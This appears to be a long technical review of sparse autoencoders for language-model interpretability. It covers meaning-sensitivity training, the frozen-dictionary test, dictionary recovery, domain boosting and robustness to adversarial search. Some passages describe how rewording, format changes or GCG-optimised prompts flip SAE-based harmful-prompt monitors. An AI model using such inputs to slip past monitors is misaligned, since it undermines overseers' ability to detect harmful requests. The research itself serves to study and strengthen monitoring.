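
| Base model | Lowest fifth of responses | Gini coefficient | Normalised error on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | +0.056 | −0.292 | 0.0000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.130 | −0.232 | −0.0004 |
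| Qwen 2.5 3B | +0.132 | −0.243 | +0.0006 |

Reconstruction of general text hardly changed. JumpReLU SAEs trained in the same way stayed within 0.001 of the standard SAEs on the lowest fifth and the Gini coefficient, so changing the activation function alone did not produce the gains.

The gains are smaller outside the families used in training. On 18 new kinds of change, the lowest fifth rose by 0.026 to 0.040, depending on the model. On sentences from real chest X-ray reports, it rose by an average of only 0.002 on GPT-2 and 0.004 on Qwen. When "left" became "right" in those reports, the lowest fifth on Qwen rose from 0.0034 to 0.0043 with the new training.

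### Equal responses are not always useful ones

A small response may come from the base model. If the activation at the last token hardly differs between "3 doses" and "8 doses", a faithful SAE should give nearly the same code for both. Balogh also divides each response by the relative change in the activation, and on this measure the lowest fifth fell on all three models. This is probably because equalising the responses means amplifying small changes in the activation and damping large ones. If two activations change by 5 and 50 per cent and both codes change by 20 per cent, the SAE has multiplied the first change by 4 and the second by 0.4.

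On GPT-2, the code moved more, but the lowest fifth of responses, measured after decoding, rose by only 0.0004. The extra movement therefore added almost nothing to the information that the SAE passes back to the base model in its reconstruction.

A larger response should make the changed meaning easier to detect, and sometimes it did. On negation in unfamiliar sentence patterns, a probe had an AUROC of 1.00 on Qwen's activations, 0.85 on the standard SAE's code, and 0.91 on the new SAE's code, so the new training recovered part of what the standard SAE had lost.

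But in a separate experiment on Qwen, where Balogh trained only on negation, the AUROC fell from 1.00 with the standard SAE to 0.81. Probes for the number of doses also did worse on all three models, by 0.04 to 0.16, as did probes for changes in severity, by 0.02 to 0.16. Balogh explains that the standard codes already separated these sentences almost perfectly, so there was little to gain. That accounts for the lack of improvement but not for losses this large. One possible cause is that the Gini coefficient depends only on how far each code moves. A probe works only if the codes move in a consistent direction, which the training doesn't encourage. In the experiment on negation, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.113 to 0.0008 while the probe got worse.

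The dose results also show that a small response isn't necessarily a blind spot. Changing a number typically moved the standard SAE's code very little, but a probe could still recover the dose perfectly from that code.

Reconstruction was worse on some specialised text, such as the X-ray reports, where Qwen's normalised error rose from 0.006–0.008 to 0.040–0.044. The average error on web text would not reveal this increase. The SAEs are also unusually dense. In one comparison, the standard versions had 7 to 35 per cent of their 4,096 latents active at a time (roughly 300 to 1,400), whereas Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs with 20 to 200 active latents. The method may work differently on the sparser SAEs that researchers usually interpret.

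### Which changes a code should register

Balogh counts synonyms ("very big" and "very large") and typos ("hopsital" for "hospital") among the changes that a code should reflect, and trains SAEs to respond more evenly to them. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* instead treats losing latents after a change of wording as a failure and trains SAEs to prevent it. Li and colleagues likewise used synonyms as harmless controls for their attacks. An SAE that improved by Balogh's standard could therefore get worse by theirs.

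Balogh's average responses show why the choice matters. Each entry gives the response of a standard SAE, then that of one trained with the Gini term:

| Change | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different number | 0.021 → 0.023 | 0.093 → 0.236 | 0.111 → 0.134 |
| Synonym | 0.043 → 0.050 | 0.142 → 0.215 | 0.199 → 0.213 |
| Typo | 0.067 → 0.081 | 0.212 → 0.676 | 0.245 → 0.289 |
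| Added "not" | 0.073 → 0.115 | 0.342 → 0.614 | 0.379 → 0.507 |

In the standard SAEs, swapping in a synonym moved the code 1.5 to 2 times as far as changing a number did. Training raised the response to almost everything, but a larger response was not necessarily better. On Gemma, a typo ended up moving the code further than an added "not". These figures come from single training runs, and for Gemma the paper also gives a much smaller change in the response to numbers, from 0.073 to 0.075.

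Balogh also ran a fairer test, which measures how well the distance between codes separates edits that change the meaning from edits that keep it. The new training raised the AUROC by 0.037 on Gemma and 0.048 on Qwen. On GPT-2 the AUROC fell by 0.010, which is within the margin of error. The benefit is therefore much smaller than the rise in raw response suggests.

Other SAEs also respond more to presentation than to some changes of fact. Mei and Ma found that wrapping a request in "Prompt:" or similar text switched off 48 per cent of the original latents, while substituting one word switched off 13 per cent. But the wrapper may also change the base model's activation more, so these percentages do not show that the SAE responded to the wrong thing.

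A single edit should change some latents and not others, so neither standard works for the code as a whole. When "hospital" becomes "hopsital", a latent for hospitals should stay on if the base model still processes it as the same word, and a latent for misspellings should switch on if the dictionary has one. When "The drug is safe" becomes "The drug is not safe", a latent for drugs should stay on and one for negation should switch on. Replacing "3 doses" with "8 doses" should change any latent that represents the quantity, but not one for medication. A synonym may change latents for the particular word, but should not change those for its meaning.

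Bolik and colleagues use a similar standard for adjectives. The latents for "shovel" should stay active in "yellow shovel", and the latents for "yellow" should become active too. They point out that a TopK SAE cannot meet this standard if k latents are already active, because each new latent replaces an old one. Counting how many latents change would penalise that SAE even when every new latent is correct.

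For monitoring, only the latents that affect the decision need to respond to a prompt's meaning rather than its wording. Mei and Ma trained linear classifiers to recognise harmful prompts from SAE latents, then changed the wording, format or context of the prompts. These edits changed between 4.2 and 9.5 per cent of the classifiers' decisions, depending on the model and the kind of edit, but a much larger share of the latents. Restoring about 20 latents to their original values corrected roughly 72 per cent of the resulting errors.

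A test for a monitoring system could therefore specify in advance which important latents each edit should change. A latent that doesn't change when it should would count as a miss, and one that changes when it shouldn't would count as a false change. The test should also record how far each edit moved the base model's activation. In a test of dose monitoring, Balogh's number pairs would check for misses, and the synonym and typo pairs would check for false changes.

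## Whether the encoder, the dictionary or the training data is at fault

When a search finds an input that an SAE reconstructs badly, the encoder may have activated the wrong latents, or the dictionary may lack a direction for part of the activation. Either can happen because the training data contained few inputs of that kind. A researcher can separate the first two causes by keeping the dictionary fixed and computing the best sparse code for that input. Nobody seems to have published this test for optimised prompts. Versions of it on ordinary text and artificial data mostly point to the dictionary, with important exceptions.

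### The frozen-dictionary test

Let $D$ be the dictionary, $b$ the decoder bias and $k$ the number of latents that the SAE activated on $x$. The lowest squared error that any code with $k$ latents could achieve is

$$E_k(x) = \min_{h \ge 0,\; \|h\|_0 \le k} \|x - b - Dh\|_2^2$$

Even the best code with $k$ latents leaves an error of $E_k(x)$, which is due to the dictionary. The encoder is responsible for any error above that. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls this excess the amortisation gap, because an SAE uses one learned encoder for every input instead of searching for the best code for each one.

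The SAEs with three latents from the first section give one example of each outcome:

| Input | Type of SAE | Its squared error | Lowest possible error | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 60° | ReLU, two latents active | 0.25 | 0 | Encoder |
| At 60° | TopK, one latent active | 0.75 | 0.75 | Limit of one latent |
| 0.6 along A, 0.8 along an uncovered coordinate | TopK, one latent active | 0.64 | 0.64 | Dictionary |

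In the first row, the encoder gives A and B values of 0.5, but values of 1 would reconstruct the input exactly. In the second row, the error falls to zero if the code is allowed to use two latents, so it makes sense to repeat the test with several values of $k$. Allowing more latents would not help in the third row.

Very large errors can be attributed to the encoder without calculating $E_k(x)$. With no active latents the decoder returns $b$, so $E_k(x)$ is at most $\|x - b\|_2^2$, and any error above that must come from the encoder. If Naihin and Stambler's SAE really returned reconstructions 9.5 times as long as the originals, nearly all of that error came from its encoder.

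In other cases the researcher has to search for the best code. There are far too many possible sets of latents to check them all. A common approximation starts with every latent at zero and repeats the step

$$h \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\big(h + \eta\,D^{\top}(x - b - Dh) - \eta\lambda\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size and $\lambda$ is a penalty that keeps the code sparse. Each step raises the latents that point towards the remaining error and lowers those that point away from it. FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, adds momentum to reduce the number of steps needed. For the input at 60 degrees, with $\eta = 2/3$ and no penalty, A and B both rise from 0 to 0.33, 0.56 and 0.70 over the first three steps, and the squared error is about 0.0003 after ten.

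The first step of iterative sparse coding, starting from a code of all zeros, has the same form as a ReLU encoder. An ordinary SAE in effect stops after this step, before correcting for overlaps between latents. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2025) proves that such an encoder cannot always find the right code, even when the problem is solvable.

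If the solver finds a code with a low error, the dictionary was good enough. If it doesn't, the dictionary may be inadequate or the solver may have missed a better code. The penalty $\lambda$ makes the latents' values too small, so the researcher should recompute those values without it once the latents are chosen. Running the same solver on ordinary tokens would help, because the dictionary leaves some error on those too.

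### New combinations of familiar features

An SAE may have trained on French text and on contracts but never on a French contract. Handling new combinations of familiar parts is called compositional generalisation. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, using artificial activations whose true features they knew.

In one setting, each activation mixes 10 of 100 features into 47 numbers. Feature 1 appears only with features from the first half of the list during training, and only with features from the second half in the test. The training data therefore includes every feature, but not these combinations.

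Barin-Pacela and colleagues pair each true feature with a different latent and measure the average correlation within the pairs, which is 1 if the SAE recovers the features perfectly. They compare SAEs with per-input coding, which uses FISTA to find a code for each activation separately. Two hybrids combine FISTA with the SAE's dictionary.

| Dictionary | How the code is found | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|
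| True features | FISTA | At least 0.83 |
| Learned by alternating between codes and dictionary | FISTA | About 0.75–0.95 |
| Learned by the SAE | SAE encoder | About 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by the SAE | FISTA, starting from zero | About 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by the SAE | FISTA, starting from the SAE's code | About 0.15–0.4 |

Replacing the encoder made little difference, but replacing the dictionary made a large one, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the dictionary. Its directions had the right lengths but often pointed the wrong way.

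TopK was an exception. With 100 features, its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, and FISTA on its dictionary scored about 0.87 on the new combinations. In a separate experiment of the same size, the TopK encoder's codes scored only about 0.35 to 0.45, even on familiar combinations. If the two experiments are comparable, the encoder was TopK's main weakness at this scale. About half of the latents the encoder activated were wrong.

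The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs were also unusual in activating about 90 per cent of their latents. When 90 latents can combine to fit 47 numbers, almost any dictionary reconstructs well, so training does little to push the dictionary towards the true directions. The SAEs that researchers interpret are far sparser, and their dictionaries may be better.

With 5,000 features, every method that had to learn a dictionary failed. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning large dictionaries is the main open problem, but a shortage of data could also explain this result. They used 5,000 training examples with 10 active features each, so each feature appeared only about ten times. With 100 features, the alternating method scored about 0.5 when each feature appeared about ten times and 0.98 when each appeared about a hundred times. But more data hardly improved the TopK and ReLU SAEs with 100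 features, and the JumpReLU SAE got worse.

A smaller experiment shows that a more powerful encoder can still fail on new combinations of features. Each activation combined two of three features into two numbers, and training never paired the first feature with the third. Adding a layer to the encoder made it recover the features almost perfectly for pairs in the training data. When given the first and third features together, the SAE activated only combinations it had seen in training. Both the encoder and the training data were at fault, since the encoder had learned which features usually occur together.

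The evidence from real language models is more limited. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, classifiers using codes from the alternating method averaged 95.8 per cent accuracy over eight text datasets, compared with 94.6 per cent for a TopK SAE and 95.6 per cent for the raw activations. This did not test new combinations, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. The study also measures the recovery of features rather than reconstruction error, so it does not show whether a search for large errors would find new combinations.

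### Inference-time optimisation on ordinary text

Engels and colleagues ran a test much closer to the frozen-dictionary test, using SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They kept each dictionary and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy method that selects latents one at a time to reduce the remaining error. Each token got as many latents as the SAE had used, about 60 on average. Computing codes this way after training is called inference-time optimisation.

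Gradient pursuit lowered the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by only 3 to 5 per cent. The nonlinear error, which a linear map from the activation cannot predict, hardly changed. Engels and colleagues suggest that gradient pursuit mainly corrects easy mistakes, such as reconstructions whose norm is too small. Most of the error on ordinary text therefore seems to come from the dictionary or the limit on active latents, although a better solver might lower it further.

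The encoder may cause more of the error on optimised prompts than on ordinary ones, because it was trained on ordinary activations, whereas a solver works on each activation from scratch. GCG could also find prompts whose activations make the encoder switch on unsuitable latents.

Running a solver on a few hundred such prompts would take little compute, though it is too slow for routine monitoring of every token. For an SAE with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B, 200 steps of FISTA take about 15 billion multiplications per token, roughly 15 times as many as running the base model up to its middle layer.

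### Good reconstruction from the wrong dictionary

A low error is weak evidence that the dictionary is right. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial 100-dimensional activations by adding about 20 of 3,200 random feature directions. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the true numbers. They counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with some latent's direction.

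In the simple setting, where every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs each explained about 0.67 of the variance, but the BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them from the same kind of data, so the activations contained enough information to recover the features, and the other training methods failed to use it.

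An untrained dictionary could reconstruct activations almost as well as these SAEs, which reached an explained variance of 0.67. Among 3,200 random directions unrelated to the true features, the 20 that align best with a given activation each have a cosine of about 0.28 with it. By a rough calculation, a suitably weighted sum of those 20 captures about 64 per cent of the activation's squared length.

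The second setting was more realistic, with some features active in one example out of 16 and others in fewer than one in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. In this setting the training data was probably part of the problem, because a rare feature contributes very little to the average loss.

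TopK's success in the simple setting may depend on choosing the right number of active latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another artificial experiment, with 128 features, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4 per cent with 20 active latents to 23.4 per cent with 50. Researchers don't know the right number for a real language model.

The artificial problem may also be harder than a real one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that even with the true dictionary, reliable recovery takes about $2k\ln(m/k)$ coordinates, where $m$ is the number of features and $k$ the number active. With 3,200 features and 20 active, that is about 200 coordinates, twice as many as Korznikov and colleagues used. If Gemma 2 2B had 16,384 features with 50 active, recovery would take about 580 coordinates, and the model has 2,304. But real features are not random directions, and nobody knows how many there are.

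Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones on real activations from Gemma 2 2B. In one version, training could not move any dictionary direction further from its random starting point than a cosine similarity of 0.8. The scores of the random baselines were close to those of fully trained SAEs:

| Measure | Random baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
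| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Classifying text from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature it has learned, while two random directions in Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The baseline latents may therefore have learned a good deal about real features. The comparison still shows that good scores on these measures do not require directions that closely match real features.

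A search for large reconstruction errors would miss a dictionary whose directions are nearly all wrong. The active latents would be misleading on nearly every input, but no input would stand out as badly reconstructed. The frozen-dictionary test would miss the problem too, since a solver can find a low-error code made of wrong directions. Running the same solver on a random dictionary of the same size is a useful check. If the random dictionary does almost as well, the low error is weak evidence that the latents are meaningful. Testing whether they are would take independent labels, as in the tests with paraphrases and changed meanings.

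### Adding the missing kind of text

If the dictionary lacks a direction because it was rarely needed to reconstruct the training data, training on more text that needs it should help. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, left an existing SAE unchanged and trained a second one to predict the first one's reconstruction error on a specialised kind of text. The second SAE had 1,024 latents, with about five active per token. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two SAEs' outputs.

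| Base model | Text | Explained variance before | After | Share of missing variance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Russian | 0.657 | 0.713 | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chemistry | 0.551 | 0.702 | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | UN debates | 0.668 | 0.756 | 27% |

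The original Qwen SAE was trained on educational web pages, and using about five more latents per token recovered half of the variance it missed on Russian text. Extra latents would lower the error a little on any text, but probably not by this much. For both models, explained variance on general text stayed within 0.004 of its original value because the new latents were rarely active there.

Koriagin and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the whole Qwen SAE on UN debates. This raised explained variance on the debates to 0.850 but lowered it on general text from 0.719 to 0.515. Adding 1,024 randomly initialised latents to the original SAE, and training only those, worked almost as well as the second SAE. The important choices seem to be training on the additional text and leaving the old latents unchanged. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the idea to a longer series of SAEs,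 each trained on the error left by the ones before it.

Another option is to train a separate SAE for one subject. *Resurrecting the Salmon* trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs had lower error than the general Gemma 2 SAEs, and their remaining error was harder to predict linearly from the activation. This suggests that the general SAEs were missing medical features that a dictionary can represent.

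Researchers often have only a few examples of the text they care about. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with 9,200 tokens from physics papers and retrieved 13.9 million similar tokens from a large web corpus. They then fine-tuned a general SAE for Gemma 1 2B on the retrieved text. With the same number of active latents, this SAE damaged the base model's predictions on physics text less than an SAE fine-tuned on the whole corpus.

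Training repeatedly on the original 9,200 tokens worked less well. It improved results on similar papers but worsened them on physics text in a different format. The same could easily happen with a small set of optimised prompts.

### Losses that weight the worst examples

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training loss to give more weight to badly reconstructed examples. If the $N$ examples in a batch have losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$, the tilted loss is

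$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,tL_i}\right)$$

The tilted loss approaches the ordinary average as $t$ approaches zero, and the largest loss in the batch as $t$ grows. For losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.3, while the tilted loss with $t = 10$ is 0.76. At that setting, the worst example has more than 99 per cent of the influence on the next training step.

On a language model with a million parameters, an SAE trained using the tilted loss with an extremely large $t$ had a lower maximum error than a standard SAE but a slightly higher average error. Its errors on rare tokens were also lower and less variable. This SAE had only 64 latents. In fine-tuning experiments on Gemma, the tilted loss produced latents that were easier to describe, and the SAE degraded the model's predictions by about the same amount at typical numbers of active latents.

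With the tilted loss, a few massive activations or corrupted passages could dominate training, so it would be sensible to normalise the errors first. The loss also acts only on the worst inputs in the training data, not on rare ones missing from the sample. Balogh's Gini term and the repair for TopK latents that drop out after a paraphrase have the same limitation, since both depend on the sentence pairs used in training.

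### Better encoders

If the frozen-dictionary test shows that a good code exists, the encoder is the part to improve. One can keep an ordinary SAE's dictionary and use FISTA to find codes for inputs that matter enough, or train a different kind of encoder. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it cannot single out a concept that no such boundary separates from the rest. TopK has more flexible boundaries but uses the same number of latents for every input.

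Their alternative, SpaDE, measures the squared distance from the activation to a learned point for each latent:

$$h = \mathrm{Sparsemax}\big(-\lambda\,d(x)\big), \qquad d_i(x) = \|x - w_i\|_2^2$$

Sparsemax turns these scores into non-negative values that sum to one, most of them zero. Nearby points get the largest values, and the number of active latents can vary. On artificial clusters, SpaDE's latents matched concepts that ReLU and JumpReLU latents could not isolate. Hindupur and colleagues also report better results on an image model and on a small language model trained on formal languages.

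Because the values sum to one, each reconstruction is a weighted average of the dictionary's directions plus the bias. Its length therefore has a fixed upper limit, even when the activation is very long. But this also prevents SpaDE from accurately reconstructing an activation far outside the range of its dictionary, so a search over activations would still find large errors.

### Retraining on inputs found by a search

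As of December 2026, no published study seems to have retrained a language-model SAE on inputs found by adversarial search, so it is unknown whether any improvement from doing so would carry over to new searches. Koriagin and colleagues trained on reconstruction errors from kinds of text they had chosen in advance. Elimadi used attacks in training to harden the base model rather than the SAE.

In the closest precedent, adversarial training made Gorton and Lewis's toy autoencoders less vulnerable, but the same kind of training caused Elimadi's autoencoders to lose their weak features. An SAE trained this way might also lower its worst error by no longer representing some rare concepts, which would make it useless to anyone who wanted to monitor those concepts.

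If the frozen-dictionary test shows that good codes exist for the mined prompts, a researcher could retrain only the encoder, so that every latent keeps its direction. If it shows that they don't, adding new latents would be better. In both cases the training data should include plenty of ordinary text, because Koriagin and colleagues lost a lot of general performance when they fine-tuned a whole SAE on one domain.

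Lower error on the mined prompts would not be enough, because the SAE could have learned only those prompts. The researcher would have to search again on the retrained SAE, using new starting points and the same amount of computation as before. A suitable control would be an SAE given the same amount of extra training on only ordinary text, since longer training can lower the error even without mined prompts.
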